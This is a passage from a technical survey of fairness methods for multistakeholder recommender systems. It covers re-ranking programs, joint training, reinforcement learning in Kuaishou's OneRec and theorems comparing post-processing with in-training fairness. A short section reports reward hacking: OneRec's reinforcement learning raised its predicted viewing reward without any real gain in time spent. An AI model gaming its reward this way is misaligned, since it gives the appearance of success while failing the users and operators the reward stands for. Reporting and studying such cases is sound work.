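subject to three conditions. Each item's probabilities add up to 1, each position's probabilities add up to 1, and the groups' exposures satisfy the operator's rule. All of these are linear in P, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over ordinary rankings produces exactly these probabilities.

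To give the two items in the example exposure in proportion to their relevance, the re-ranker should put the more relevant one first about 54.5% of the time. Its average exposure is then 0.545 × 1 + 0.455 × 0.63 = 0.83, against 0.80 for the other item. Varying the order hardly affects users, because the items are almost equally relevant.

The guarantee applies to average exposure over many draws, so a shop can still come second on any one page. The program is also a much larger computation than a sort. Ranking 100 items means choosing 10,000 probabilities, and a personalized service would need to do this for every request.

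### Integer programs for several stakeholders

An integer program can put users, sellers and the platform into one problem. Its variables are yes-or-no decisions, with x(u, i) = 1 if user u sees item i and 0 otherwise. *Multistakeholder recommendation with provider constraints* (2018) maximizes value to users subject to a separate set of constraints for each stakeholder. A simple version would be:

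- maximize the sum of score(u, i) · x(u, i)
- give every user exactly K items
- give every provider d at least m(d) slots.

An exact solution meets every constraint, if any solution does. But a platform with a million users and 500 candidates for each would have 500 million decisions to make, and general integer programs can become too slow to solve as they grow. The 2018 paper's method therefore moves the constraints into a Lagrangian, as in the two-user example, and searches for the multipliers step by step. Each provider's multiplier is a bonus that rises if the provider has fewer slots than the minimum and falls if it has more.

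In the two-user example, there is only one bonus to find. Suppose the layer starts at 0 and raises the bonus by 0.04 for each missing slot:

| Bonus | Slots for small sellers | Expected clicks | Upper limit on clicks if the goal is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 2.81 | 2.73 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The last column is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each bonus. No lists that meet the goal can get more clicks than this limit, so an operator can tell how far a solution is from the best possible before the search ends. At a bonus of 0.16, the limit equals the clicks achieved and the search can stop.

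Such score adjustments always exist if each item has one provider and the constraints apply only to slot counts, because the problem is then a network flow problem with a whole-number optimum. The layer may still have to break ties between items with the same adjusted score. The guarantee can fail when groups overlap, for instance if the platform sets minimums for small sellers, local sellers and new sellers at the same time.

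Some integer programs replace the constraints with penalties. Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024), in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, propose CP-FairRank, which maximizes the total score minus

λ₁ · (gap in quality between user groups) + λ₂ · (gap in exposure between item groups)

The re-ranking layer uses penalties rather than an equality constraint, because a constraint could greatly reduce accuracy. Each item in a list adds a fixed amount to the penalties, so finding the best solution requires no special solver. The layer adjusts each score once and sorts, so the computation grows only with the number of users times the number of candidates per user. It adds a bonus to the scores of unpopular items and subtracts the same amount from those of popular ones. It also gives relevance more weight for users who are not very active and less weight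 for the most active. Any narrowing of the gap between these users may therefore come partly from worse lists for the active ones.

CP-FairRank's penalty also has no target. It is the exposure of popular items minus that of unpopular ones, with the sign kept, so the objective continues to improve as exposure shifts to unpopular items, even after the two are equal. *Provider Fairness and Beyond-Accuracy Trade-offs in Recommender Systems* (Karimi, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler program that also keeps the sign to several base models. On data from the book site BookCrossing, one base model gave popular books only 1,968 of 11,360 slots, and re-ranking reduced this to zero. Another gave popular books all 11,360 slots, and re-ranking changed none of them, probably because the gap between the model's scores for popular and unpopular books was too large.

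A constraint would have stopped the first adjustment at the target and shown that the second failed. An operator who uses a penalty therefore has to check the resulting exposure for every new base model.

### Prices that change as users arrive

A live service can't wait for all of the day's users to arrive before making their lists. In the example, suppose user 1 comes first, while the bonus is still zero. The layer shows user 1 only large sellers, and can then reach its goal only by giving user 2 both small sellers. This loses 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39 clicks, more than twice as many as the best solution loses. If the layer had started with a bonus of 0.16 learned from earlier traffic, it would have given user 1 the right list.

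Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, update the prices after every request. Their method aims at max-min fairness, which means improving the position of the worst-off provider. For a period with T users, it maximizes

average total score per list + λ · min over providers p of ( e(p) / γ(p) )

where e(p) is the number of slots that provider p receives and γ(p) is its maximum, set in proportion to the size of its catalogue. For each user, the layer

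1. divides each item's score by T and subtracts the current price of its provider
2. excludes providers that have used up their maximum
3. shows the K items with the highest results
4. raises the prices of providers that are getting a lot of exposure and lowers those of providers that are getting little.

Prices can fall below zero, and a negative price is a bonus. The setting λ is the maximum total of all providers' bonuses, with each bonus multiplied by that provider's maximum number of slots.

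The prices are sometimes wrong, especially at the start of a period, when *P-MMF* resets them all to zero. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting loss compared with a solution computed with all the users known in advance. With a suitable step size, the bound grows with the square root of T, more slowly than the number of users. But the method doesn't guarantee any provider a minimum number of slots, and if λ is small, the worst-off provider may still get very few.

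In tests on four public datasets, P-MMF scored higher on its own objective than seven other re-rankers, usually by 2% or less. One of the seven adjusts scores according to how far each provider is ahead of the worst-off one. That re-ranker scored within 5% of P-MMF in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a platform might reasonably try this simpler rule first.

Re-ranking took 20 to 40 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor and barely slowed down as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items. This is because the layer needs only one score adjustment per provider, however many items each one sells. Xu and colleagues kept the number of providers constant in this test, assuming it is small and stable. In their data from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, the 23 providers were cities. A craft market with a million sellers would need a million adjustments, and most sellers would appear too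 rarely for the layer to learn a good one.

### Limits on the losses of user groups

The methods above mostly protect sellers, and the losses can fall on a few users, as they did on user 1. *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) combines a minimum exposure for every producer with protection for the groups of users who lose most.

The operator guarantees each producer a fraction γ of the highest minimum that every producer could get at once. For each group of users, the loss is the average share of relevance that members give up compared with their own best K items. In the example, user 1's loss would be 0.17 / 1.65 ≈ 10%.

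The layer then minimizes the average loss of the worst-off groups, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. With G groups and a setting α, it minimizes

τ + 1 / ((1 − α) · G) · sum over groups of max(loss − τ, 0)

where τ acts as a threshold that the layer also chooses. With ten groups and α = 0.8, the result is the average loss of the two worst-off groups. With α = 0, it is the average of all ten. In one set of tests, Seputis and colleagues used 18 groups and α = 0.95. The worst 5% of 18 groups is less than one group, so the layer was in effect protecting only the single worst-off group.

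An operator can also add a constraint that sets a minimum for the platform's sales. This makes the framework one of the most complete for several stakeholders, but it still sets no firm limit on the user groups' losses. It reduces them only as far as the other constraints allow, so they may still be high.

Seputis and colleagues compared an exact solver with faster approximations. One allows fractions of a recommendation, solves the resulting linear program and gives each user the K items with the largest fractions. With 500 users and 500 producers, it matched the exact solver's average relevance and broke no constraints. Other approximations were less reliable. One that rounded the fractions by lottery gave about 6% of users lists that were too short and left 7% of producers below their minimum.

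These are offline experiments with at most 10,000 users and 10,000 producers, one item per producer and equal attention to every position. Seputis and colleagues present the framework as a way to study trade-offs and don't claim it is fast enough for a large live service. A platform could still use it offline to work out suitable bonuses, then apply them with an ordinary sort.

### LinkedIn's correction of scores by group

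Some re-rankers try to correct the base model's errors before imposing any quota. Such errors can arise when LinkedIn recommends people a member might want to connect with. Members who rarely visit the site receive fewer invitations, so they appear less often in the training data. The model may underrate them even when other members would like to invite them.

Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, replace each score with a percentile. They rank a new infrequent member's score against the scores of infrequent members who were recommended and then invited, and do the same separately for frequent members. If a score of 0.5 is higher than 90% of those scores for infrequent members, and 0.7 is higher than 90% of them for frequent members, both become 0.90. People who would receive an invitation then have the same distribution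 of scores in both groups, a condition known as equality of opportunity.

Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal distributions among people who would *not* receive an invitation. To meet it, the layer divides the range of scores into intervals, such as 100 of equal width, and moves scores between them at random. A linear program chooses the probabilities of these moves so that both conditions hold and scores change as little as possible on average. Because this lottery moves individual scores, it doesn't need a new linear program for every request, unlike the lottery over whole rankings.

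Both corrections rely on past invitations, which depend partly on position. If the model has underrated infrequent members, many of their potential invitations are missing from the log because few users scrolled down to them. Nandy and colleagues correct for this much as Wang and Joachims do with clicks. They count each invitation at position j as 1/w(j) invitations, where w(j) is the chance that someone who would have been invited if ranked first is also invited at position j.

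Nandy and colleagues estimate w(j) by comparing neighbouring positions in the existing log, because shuffling the recommendations, the surest way to measure it, makes them worse for users. People in fifth place usually have slightly lower scores than those in fourth, so the method reweights the fifth-place results to match the fourth-place scores. The remaining difference in the invitation rate estimates the effect of moving down one position. Multiplying these effects gives w(j) for each position. The method assumes that position has the same proportional effect on everyone, which would be wrong if, for example, users scroll further to find people they know well.

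The correction is fast enough for a large service. On a laptop, with five million simulated recommendations, estimating the effect of position took 7 seconds, the percentile method took 9 and the linear program took 100. The live system then only has to look up the new score, or draw it at random from the stored probabilities.

LinkedIn learned the corrections from two weeks of data, then tested both versions on real traffic, applying the corrections to each user's top 100 candidates. With the percentile method, invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.7% and accepted invitations by 4.9%. With equalized odds, the increases were 2.8% and 2.3%. Neither version produced a statistically significant change for frequent members. But if frequent members receive most of the invitations, a small percentage loss among them could offset much of the gain and be hard to detect.

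In a simulation, the percentile method increased the total number of positive responses, but the simulated scores were designed with a large error. People in one group to whom the user would not respond had an average score of 2.0, while people in the other group to whom the user would respond averaged only 1.6. Removing such an error helps users as well as the group that the model underrated. The scores in the two-user example are already calibrated, so there is no such error to remove, and every slot given to a small seller reduces clicks.

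## Training the model on several goals at once

Joint training changes the base model, so the live system may need no extra step to serve the stakeholder goal. But the goal has to be in a form that training can use, and training on it affects more than the items it concerns. In a model that scores items by multiplying vectors, a user's vector enters every score for that user. Adjusting that vector to favour one small seller's mugs also changes that user's other scores.

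### A penalty for missing the goal

The simplest method is the weighted penalty, which minimizes L(clicks) + λ · L(goal). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2022) designed four such penalties for a method called Multi-FR in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*. Two concern items, grouped by popularity or film genre, and two concern users, grouped by gender or age.

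The penalty for items is

L(providers) = sum over groups of (exposure − target exposure)²

where a group's exposure is the average per item. Position r has the weight γ^r, so with γ = 0.5 the first two places are worth 0.5 and 0.25. To set the target, the method lets the items that a user chose in the training log share the top places equally, while all other items share the rest. Suppose a user chose two items, one from a large seller and one from a small seller. Each then has a target of (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375.

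This target depends on the log, so an item that a user would have liked but never saw counts as irrelevant. The penalty therefore can't correct for neglect that has already shaped the data.

The penalty for users is based on the squared differences in NDCG between user groups at every list length from 1 to 20. Training can reduce these differences by improving recommendations for the worse-off group or by making them worse for the better-off group. Only the accuracy term in the objective discourages making recommendations worse.

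### Making ranks differentiable

Training improves a model in many small steps. Each step calculates how much a tiny increase in each parameter would change the objective, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the objective. These rates of change, called derivatives, together form the gradient.

Ranks have no useful derivative. In the example with two users, user 1's third slot goes to a large seller's item with a score of 0.50, and a small seller's item is fourth with 0.48. Raising the lower score to 0.49 changes no position, so exposure and the penalty stay the same. The derivative is zero, so it gives training no signal to keep raising the score, even though the item jumps to third place once its score passes 0.50.

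One solution is to replace the rank with a smooth approximation. An item's rank is 1 plus the number of items that score higher. A smooth version is

smooth rank(i) = 1 + sum over other items j of σ( (s(j) − s(i)) / τ )

where s is the score and σ is the logistic function. An item far above i adds nearly 1 to the sum, an item far below adds almost nothing, and an item with the same score adds 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the small seller's item at 0.48 has a smooth rank of 3.49, and raising its score to 0.49 improves this to 3.36. Training now has a slope to follow.

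A smaller τ makes the smooth rank more accurate but weakens this signal. With τ = 0.01, the smooth rank is 3.88, closer to the true rank of 4, but the small seller's other item, at 0.40, is now too far from its neighbours for a small change to have much effect. The method also takes a lot of computation because it compares every item with every other. For the 9,703 items in the largest catalogue that Wu and colleagues tested, a full calculation takes about 94 million comparisons per user.

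A stochastic policy, which samples the ranking at random, is another way to give training a gradient. The Plackett–Luce model fills each place with one of the remaining items, chosen with probability proportional to exp(s), where s is the item's score. If two items' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring item ranks above the other 88% of the time. Narrowing the gap to 1.9 lowers this to 87%, so expected exposure changes gradually with the scores.

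Multi-FR combines the two ideas by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and then calculating smooth ranks from the noisy scores. Sorting by these noisy scores gives exactly the Plackett–Luce lottery. The live system should use a similar lottery, because sorting by the scores without noise may give providers quite different exposure from what the training balanced.

### Weights on training examples

Reweighting avoids the problem of ranks because it changes only how much each logged click counts. The objective becomes the sum of w(u, v) · loss(u, v) over the examples, where w(u, v) is the weight of user u's interaction with item v. If clicks on small sellers' items have a weight of 2 and all others have a weight of 1, a poor prediction for a small seller's item adds as much to the objective as two equally poor predictions for a large seller's items.

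The weights must be chosen, and Ada2Fair, the method in *Promoting Two-sided Fairness with Adaptive Weights for Providers and Customers in Recommendation* (2024), uses a weight generator to estimate them during training. It aims to help both niche providers and inactive customers, so each weight depends on the provider and the customer in an interaction.

Reweighting is easy to add to an existing training program, but it does little for new providers because a seller with no clicks, for example, has no positive examples to weight. It also weights prediction errors rather than exposure, so an operator still has to check how many slots small sellers get.

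### Constraints with learned multipliers

With a fixed λ, the operator finds out only after training how much exposure the penalty has produced. The operator can instead set a target, such as small sellers getting at least a third of all exposure, and let the program adjust λ during training. After each batch of examples, the program raises λ if small sellers have less than a third and lowers it, though not below zero, if they have more.

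The re-ranking layer in the earlier example set its bonus in much the same way, by raising it for each missing slot. But a re-ranker can re-sort the lists with the new bonus immediately, whereas a model takes many batches to respond, and the multiplier may keep rising in the meantime and overshoot. A model that meets the target on the training data may also still miss it on live traffic.

FairDual, from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, connects learned multipliers to reweighting. It starts from a constraint that the prediction loss of the worst-off group must not exceed a limit. The researchers show that this is equivalent to giving each group g the weight

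s(g) = 1 − μ(g)

in the ordinary training objective, where μ is the constraint's multiplier, or price. P-MMF, the re-ranker that adjusts prices as users arrive, subtracts such a price from the scores of a provider's items. FairDual subtracts it from the weight of the group's training examples. A negative price is a bonus in both cases, so a group with a price of −0.5 has a weight of 1.5.

For each batch, FairDual

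1. weights the examples and adjusts the model
2. estimates from a random sample of items how much ranking score each group is getting
3. raises the prices of groups that are getting a lot and lowers those of groups that are getting little.

As with P-MMF, the operator still chooses a λ, which caps the total of the bonuses.

Training in batches causes an error when the objective includes the loss of the worst-off group. The total prediction loss is the sum of the losses in the batches, but the worst-off group's loss doesn't add up this way, because a different group can be worst off in each batch. Suppose small sellers have a loss of 3 in one batch and 1 in the next, while large sellers have 1 and then 3. Both groups have a total loss of 4, so neither is worse off. But adding the highest group loss from each batch gives 6, and training favours small sellers in the first batch and large sellers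 in the second.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting error the Jensen gap. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the gap grew with smaller batches and more groups. FairDual reduces it by carrying dual variables (shadow prices) over from one batch to the next. With a suitable step size, the proven upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

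In tests on news data, FairDual improved both fairness and accuracy. With a recommender built on a language model, the ranking score of the worst-off 20% of groups rose by 73%, and NDCG for the top five rose from 0.0102 to 0.0115. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to giving neglected groups some extra weight, which corrects the model's bias toward popular items. Accuracy fell again as they increased λ further. The recommender was trained on only 1,024 examples and was very inaccurate to begin with, so a well-trained commercial model may have less of this bias to correct.

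### One prediction head per goal

A model can predict several outcomes at once, with the choice between them made later. The outcomes share the model's early layers, which then branch into separate outputs, called heads, each with its own loss. One head might predict a click, another a purchase, and a third whether making a sale will lead a new seller to stay.

To order the items, the system still has to combine the heads' predictions, for example in a weighted sum like the one in X's feed. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced a series of stages at the streaming service Yandex Music, including more than 15 sources of candidates. When it makes the list, the system orders items by such a sum, with fixed weights. In a live test, the new model increased the number of active users by 1.41%.

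Someone must still set these weights. In the two-user example, suppose one output predicted clicks and another was 1 for small sellers' items and 0 for the rest. A weight of 0.16 on the second output would then have the same effect as the re-ranker's bonus. As at X, the operator can change this weight without retraining, and the click prediction can remain an estimate of clicks alone.

Heads that share layers can still interfere with each other. *OneRanker* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in advertising on Tencent's WeiXin Channels, where the model must find advertisements that interest users and also make money for the platform. The two goals compete if they share a single representation. If the candidate generator ignores value to the platform, it may discard valuable advertisements before they reach the ranker.

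OneRanker gives interest and value separate task vectors and heads. It arranges the tasks in a sequence, such as impression, click, purchase and value, so that later tasks can use what the model has computed for earlier ones but not the reverse. Another loss trains the generating part to favor items that the ranking part would rank highly. In the first live phase, on 5% of traffic, one measure of sales value rose by 1.34%.

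### Searching for a Pareto-optimal compromise

With five goals, testing combinations of fixed weights can take many training runs, and the best weights may change as training proceeds. Multi-FR therefore recalculates the weights for every batch. It uses the gradient of each loss to look for a step that improves all the goals at once.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The accuracy loss has the gradient (2, 0) and the fairness loss has (−1, 1), so the two goals disagree about the first parameter. Adding the gradients gives (1, 1). A small step against this sum lowers the accuracy loss but leaves the fairness loss unchanged. Multi-FR instead chooses the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two goals with gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight of the first is

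α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. Here α is 4/10 = 0.4, and the combined gradient is 0.4 · (2, 0) + 0.6 · (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

When the shortest combination is zero, no small step improves every goal, and the search stops at a Pareto-stationary point. Every Pareto-optimal solution, in which no goal can improve unless another gets worse, is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal.

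There are usually many Pareto-optimal solutions, ranging from very accurate to very fair, and the gradients can't determine which one the platform should choose. Wu and colleagues train the model five times and keep the run whose highest loss is lowest, so that no goal does too badly. However, the losses are in different units, and multiplying the exposure penalty by 100 would change which run is kept. The method therefore still involves a choice about the goals' relative importance, though that choice is harder to see than a λ.

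On 100,000 MovieLens ratings, Multi-FR with goals for gender and genre lowered NDCG for the top ten from 0.264 to 0.252. The gap between men and women shrank by 27%, the provider penalty by 32%, and the Gini index fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Three re-rankers applied to the same base model had slightly lower NDCG and a higher Gini index than Multi-FR. These results favour joint training, but each re-ranker defined fairness differently from Multi-FR.

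### Reinforcement learning in OneRec

Reinforcement learning does not require a differentiable goal. The model produces some outputs, each receives a reward, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward can depend on anything the platform can calculate, including whether a video comes from a content farm.

Kuaishou uses this method in OneRec, a single model that replaces most stages of its video recommender. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the old system had hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform. Engineers applied them at different stages, and fixing a problem at one stage could cause another elsewhere.

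OneRec represents each video by three codes and generates them one after another, much as a chatbot generates words. The first version, described in *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), generated whole lists of videos. A separate reward model scored several lists for each user, and training made OneRec more likely to generate the best-scoring list and less likely to generate the worst. Watch time rose by 1.6%.

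The version in the technical report samples 512 videos for each of a random 1% of the users in its training data. Each video i has a reward r(i), which the method compares with the others:

A(i) = ( r(i) − average reward ) / standard deviation of the rewards

Videos with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Ordinary training on the log continues at the same time and keeps the model stable.

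The main reward is a "P-Score", which a neural network learns from several reactions, such as long views and likes. The report presents it as a personalized alternative to weights set by hand. But the network learns one number p by minimizing a weighted sum of losses, one for each reaction. If it fitted the data perfectly, that number would be

p = ( sum of w · probability of the reaction ) / ( sum of w )

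With equal weights, a video with a 50% chance of a long view and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.30. The team still sets the weights w, but does so when training the reward model rather than when the system runs.

### A lower reward for viral videos

Many creators on Kuaishou are "viral content farms", which mostly post clipped or recycled videos of uneven quality. When OneRec ran without filters after the model, the share of these videos in users' feeds rose significantly. The team responded by changing the reward. Once viral videos exceed a chosen share f of recommendations, the reward becomes

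- r′(i) = α · r(i) if video i is viral, with α between 0 and 1
- r′(i) = r(i) otherwise.

This approach demotes viral videos through training. It cut their exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and time spent in the app remained stable.

The effect of α depends on what else the model has sampled. Suppose four videos have rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first is viral. Its A is +1.3. With α = 0.8, its reward falls to 0.4 and its A to +0.9, so training still makes it more likely. With α = 0.5, its reward falls to 0.25 and its A to −0.5, so training makes it less likely. If all four videos were viral, multiplying every reward by α would leave every A unchanged, so the demotion has no effect for a user whose sampled videos are all viral.

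A re-ranking layer can also multiply the scores of viral videos by 0.5, although the technical report calls this kind of control "fundamentally unavailable in traditional recommendation systems". The team published no comparison with such a layer. The report also omits f, α, and the share of viral videos before and after, so we can't tell from the 9.59% whether that share fell to f.

### Reward hacking and invalid outputs

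Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. The OneRec team reports a "slight" case in a reinforcement learning experiment that used only the predicted probability of viewing as the reward. Sampling videos from the current model instead of the original one raised this prediction by 5.6%, but time spent in the app barely changed, going from 1.51% to 1.56% above the old system. The team attributes this to a poorly defined reward.

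A second drawback of the same reward was that people watched fewer videos, though for longer. When the system generated 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning increased the gain in watch time over the old system from 1.62% to 3.17%, but the number of videos viewed fell from 4.18% below the old system to 9.87% below it. With the P-Score as the reward, watch time, time in the app and the number of views all rose, each by less than 1%.

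Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at generating valid codes, which the reward did not cover. More than half of the code sequences it generated no longer matched any real video. The team attributes this to training that lowered the probability of many valid videos to the level of invalid codes.

It therefore added a reward for valid output. When it applied this reward only to the model's five most likely outputs, those soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 outputs rose and then fell. Applying it to five outputs chosen at random raised overall validity to 95%, and watch time rose by 0.30%. Training that rewards a stakeholder goal only in the top few results may likewise leave the rest of the list unchanged or worse.

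### Selection after the single model

OneRec did best when another step chose among its outputs. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the team compared two versions with the old system. One showed the model's own top results, and the other let the reward model select from its candidates. These are the changes in the main Kuaishou feed:

| | OneRec's own top results | With selection by the reward model |
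|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |

Kuaishou considers a 0.1% change in app time significant, so the model alone only matched the old system. The gain came from a late selection step, which is a form of re-ranking even though it uses the same reward model that guided training. Such a step can undo a goal that training has achieved. For instance, if it scored viral videos without the factor α, it could bring back some that training had made rarer. Gryphon-v2 puts this step inside the model. One part generates candidates, and another, trained on a larger model's scores, ranks them.

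### Better rankings from a worse candidate set

Reinforcement learning can also leave a later step with worse candidates. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative recommender on five sets of Amazon reviews and compared it before and after reinforcement learning. For each test user, they checked how high the model ranked the item the user chose next. On office products, NDCG for the top ten rose from 0.116 to 0.126, but the share of users whose chosen item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

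The top of the list improved on all five datasets, though only slightly on one. Beyond the first hundred places, the model found a smaller share of the chosen items on every dataset, usually by less than 2 percentage points. A test of only the first ten results would have missed this loss. An industrial system may have had the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a system at the shopping site Taobao that passes 1,500 candidates to its ranker. The system's developers found little benefit from reinforcement learning and did not deploy it.

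This happens because the log records only one next item per user. The method samples 16 candidates, rewards the recorded item if it is among them and lowers the scores of the other 15. Many of those are good recommendations that the user happened not to choose. A printer owner who bought paper might equally have bought black ink, but training lowers the ink's score. Because users share the model's parameters, the score also falls for similar users, including some who will buy ink next. If the ink isn't among their 16 candidates, nothing in their own examples raises its score again.

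Further experiments support this account. Removing the downward pushes eliminated the loss, but also the gain at the top. With only the downward pushes, the share of chosen items in the top 500 fell by about 20 percentage points.

The remedy adds a term to the objective that takes 16 items outside the sampled candidates for each user and penalizes changes in those items' scores relative to one another. On office products, this restored the share in the top 500 to 52.1% and kept the gain at the top. On the other four datasets, it brought the share back to its original level or slightly above.

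This problem may be less severe in OneRec, since its P-Score rates every sampled video instead of treating all but one as wrong. The effect on providers is also uncertain. The items that lost most were plausible ones the model often sampled, while items it had never sampled in training moved up, so some obscure sellers might gain. An operator who plans to re-rank the output of such a model should compare both the accuracy of the top ten and each group's share of the candidate set before and after reinforcement learning.

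## When re-ranking can match joint training: the mathematical results

Re-ranking can sometimes match joint training, even though a re-ranking layer usually receives only scores and a few facts about the items, while joint training can use everything in the log. Researchers have studied this mostly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and found that the best fair rule often needs only an accurate score and a group label. The argument extends to ranked lists, but only under conditions that real recommenders often don't meet.

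### Group thresholds on an accurate score

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied courts that decide which defendants to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, given everything the court knows about that person. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If d is the probability that a rule detains a given defendant, the value of the rule is

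average of d · (p − c) over all defendants

Without a fairness requirement, the court should therefore detain everyone whose p is at least c.

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of black and white defendants, a condition known as demographic parity. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, so the best rule is a separate threshold for each group, for example 0.2 for black defendants and 0.1 for white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group thresholds are also best when the court must detain equal shares of the people in each group who would not have committed a crime. In both cases the court keeps the same estimate of p and changes only how it uses it, as with a re-ranking layer.

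This proof assumes that the values of p are spread continuously between 0 and 1. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) removes that assumption. Without it, the best rule may need a lottery among the people exactly at the threshold. For example, if everyone in a group has the same p and the rule must select half of them, a threshold alone would select all of them or none.

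Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out where the thresholds should be. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the ordinary threshold is 1/2. Under demographic parity, it becomes

- 1/2 + t / (2 · population share) for the group selected too often
- 1/2 − t / (2 · population share) for the group selected too rarely

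where t is the smallest adjustment that brings the gap in selection rates down to the permitted level. With two groups of equal size and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering a group's threshold by 0.1 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to its members' scores, so this adjustment is a bonus like the one in the two-user example.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the two-user example, each further slot for small sellers likewise loses more clicks than the last.

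### Why the other features add nothing

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a threshold rule need not do worse than a model trained with the fairness goal, even though the rule uses only one number and a group label and the model can use hundreds of features.

Suppose a bank has a fair rule that uses every feature of an applicant, and a second rule that uses only the applicant's group and true probability of repaying. For each applicant, the second rule picks at random another person with the same group and probability, and makes the decision the original rule would make for that person. Within each group, it approves the same share of those who will repay, and the same share of those who will default, as the original. It therefore has the same error rates and is equally fair by any criterion that depends only on decisions, groups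 and outcomes.

This argument covers criteria for which the best rule looks strange. Suppose the people a bank approves must repay at the same rate in each group. Half of group A would repay with probability 0.9. The other half, and everyone in group B, would repay with probability 0.6. If the bank has to lend to both groups, it can meet the criterion only by rejecting the applicants in group A who are most likely to repay.

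*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that criteria of this kind can require an upper threshold, which selects people *below* a certain score. Sufficiency, a stricter criterion, also requires equal repayment rates among the people the bank rejects. The best rule that satisfies it is more complex than a single threshold per group.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extended the threshold results to partial fairness and to other principles, such as helping the worst-off group. They found that the best possible trade-off depends on the population, the gains and losses from decisions, and the fairness measure, and that it is the same whether a method acts before, during or after training. Joint training can therefore have a better trade-off in principle only if one of the conditions for these results fails, for example because the score is inaccurate.

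No real model has perfect scores, but small errors add only limited loss. Within each group and outcome, the share of people whose estimated score exceeds a threshold may differ from the share whose true probability does. Let d be the largest such difference at any threshold. Hardt and colleagues proved that a fair rule based on the estimated scores can have an average loss within 2√2 · d of the best fair rule's. If d is 0.01 and each wrong decision has a loss of 1, the gap is less than 0.03 per person. The bound holds for equality of opportunity and for equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default.

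### A case in which correction does no better than chance

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a case in which correcting a finished model fails completely. In one version, half of all loan applicants repay. The group label matches the outcome 95% of the time, with group 1 mostly repaying and group 0 mostly defaulting. One other feature, say a good payment history, matches the outcome 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, this feature is unrelated to the group.

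The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It is wrong only 5% of the time, but it violates equalized odds as badly as possible. A later step that receives only these decisions and the group labels can't distinguish between members of the same group, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, which makes it wrong half the time. Yet approving everyone with a good payment history also satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

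The correction fails because the yes-or-no answers have discarded the payment history. Probabilities would have preserved it:

| Group | Good payment history | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 |
| 1 | no | 0.68 |
| 0 | yes | 0.32 |
| 0 | no | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approves exactly the people with a good payment history. With these scores, adjusting the output gives the best fair rule.

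Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved a more general result about yes-or-no answers. Under equalized odds, joint training can achieve every pair of true and false positive rates that a later correction can, so with the same objective it does at least as well. They note, however, that the result concerns corrections of yes-or-no answers and is compatible with Hardt and colleagues' optimality proof for ideal scores. Re-rankers generally receive scores, so this theorem alone is a weak argument against them.

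A second example from Woodworth and colleagues is more relevant to recommenders because the scores themselves are poor. The model is a linear formula that can use only one feature. It uses the group label, which is slightly more informative than payment history, so everyone in a group gets the same score. Adjusting these scores later cannot recover the information in the payment history. The corrected model has a squared error of 0.25, the same as predicting 0.5 for everyone, while a fair model of the same type has 0.09. When a model is this limited, its training should include the goal, so that the goal can affect which feature it uses.

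Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness must be part of training. Their own method trains with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, but it also uses the other half to correct the remaining unfairness after training.

### A correction that uses the features

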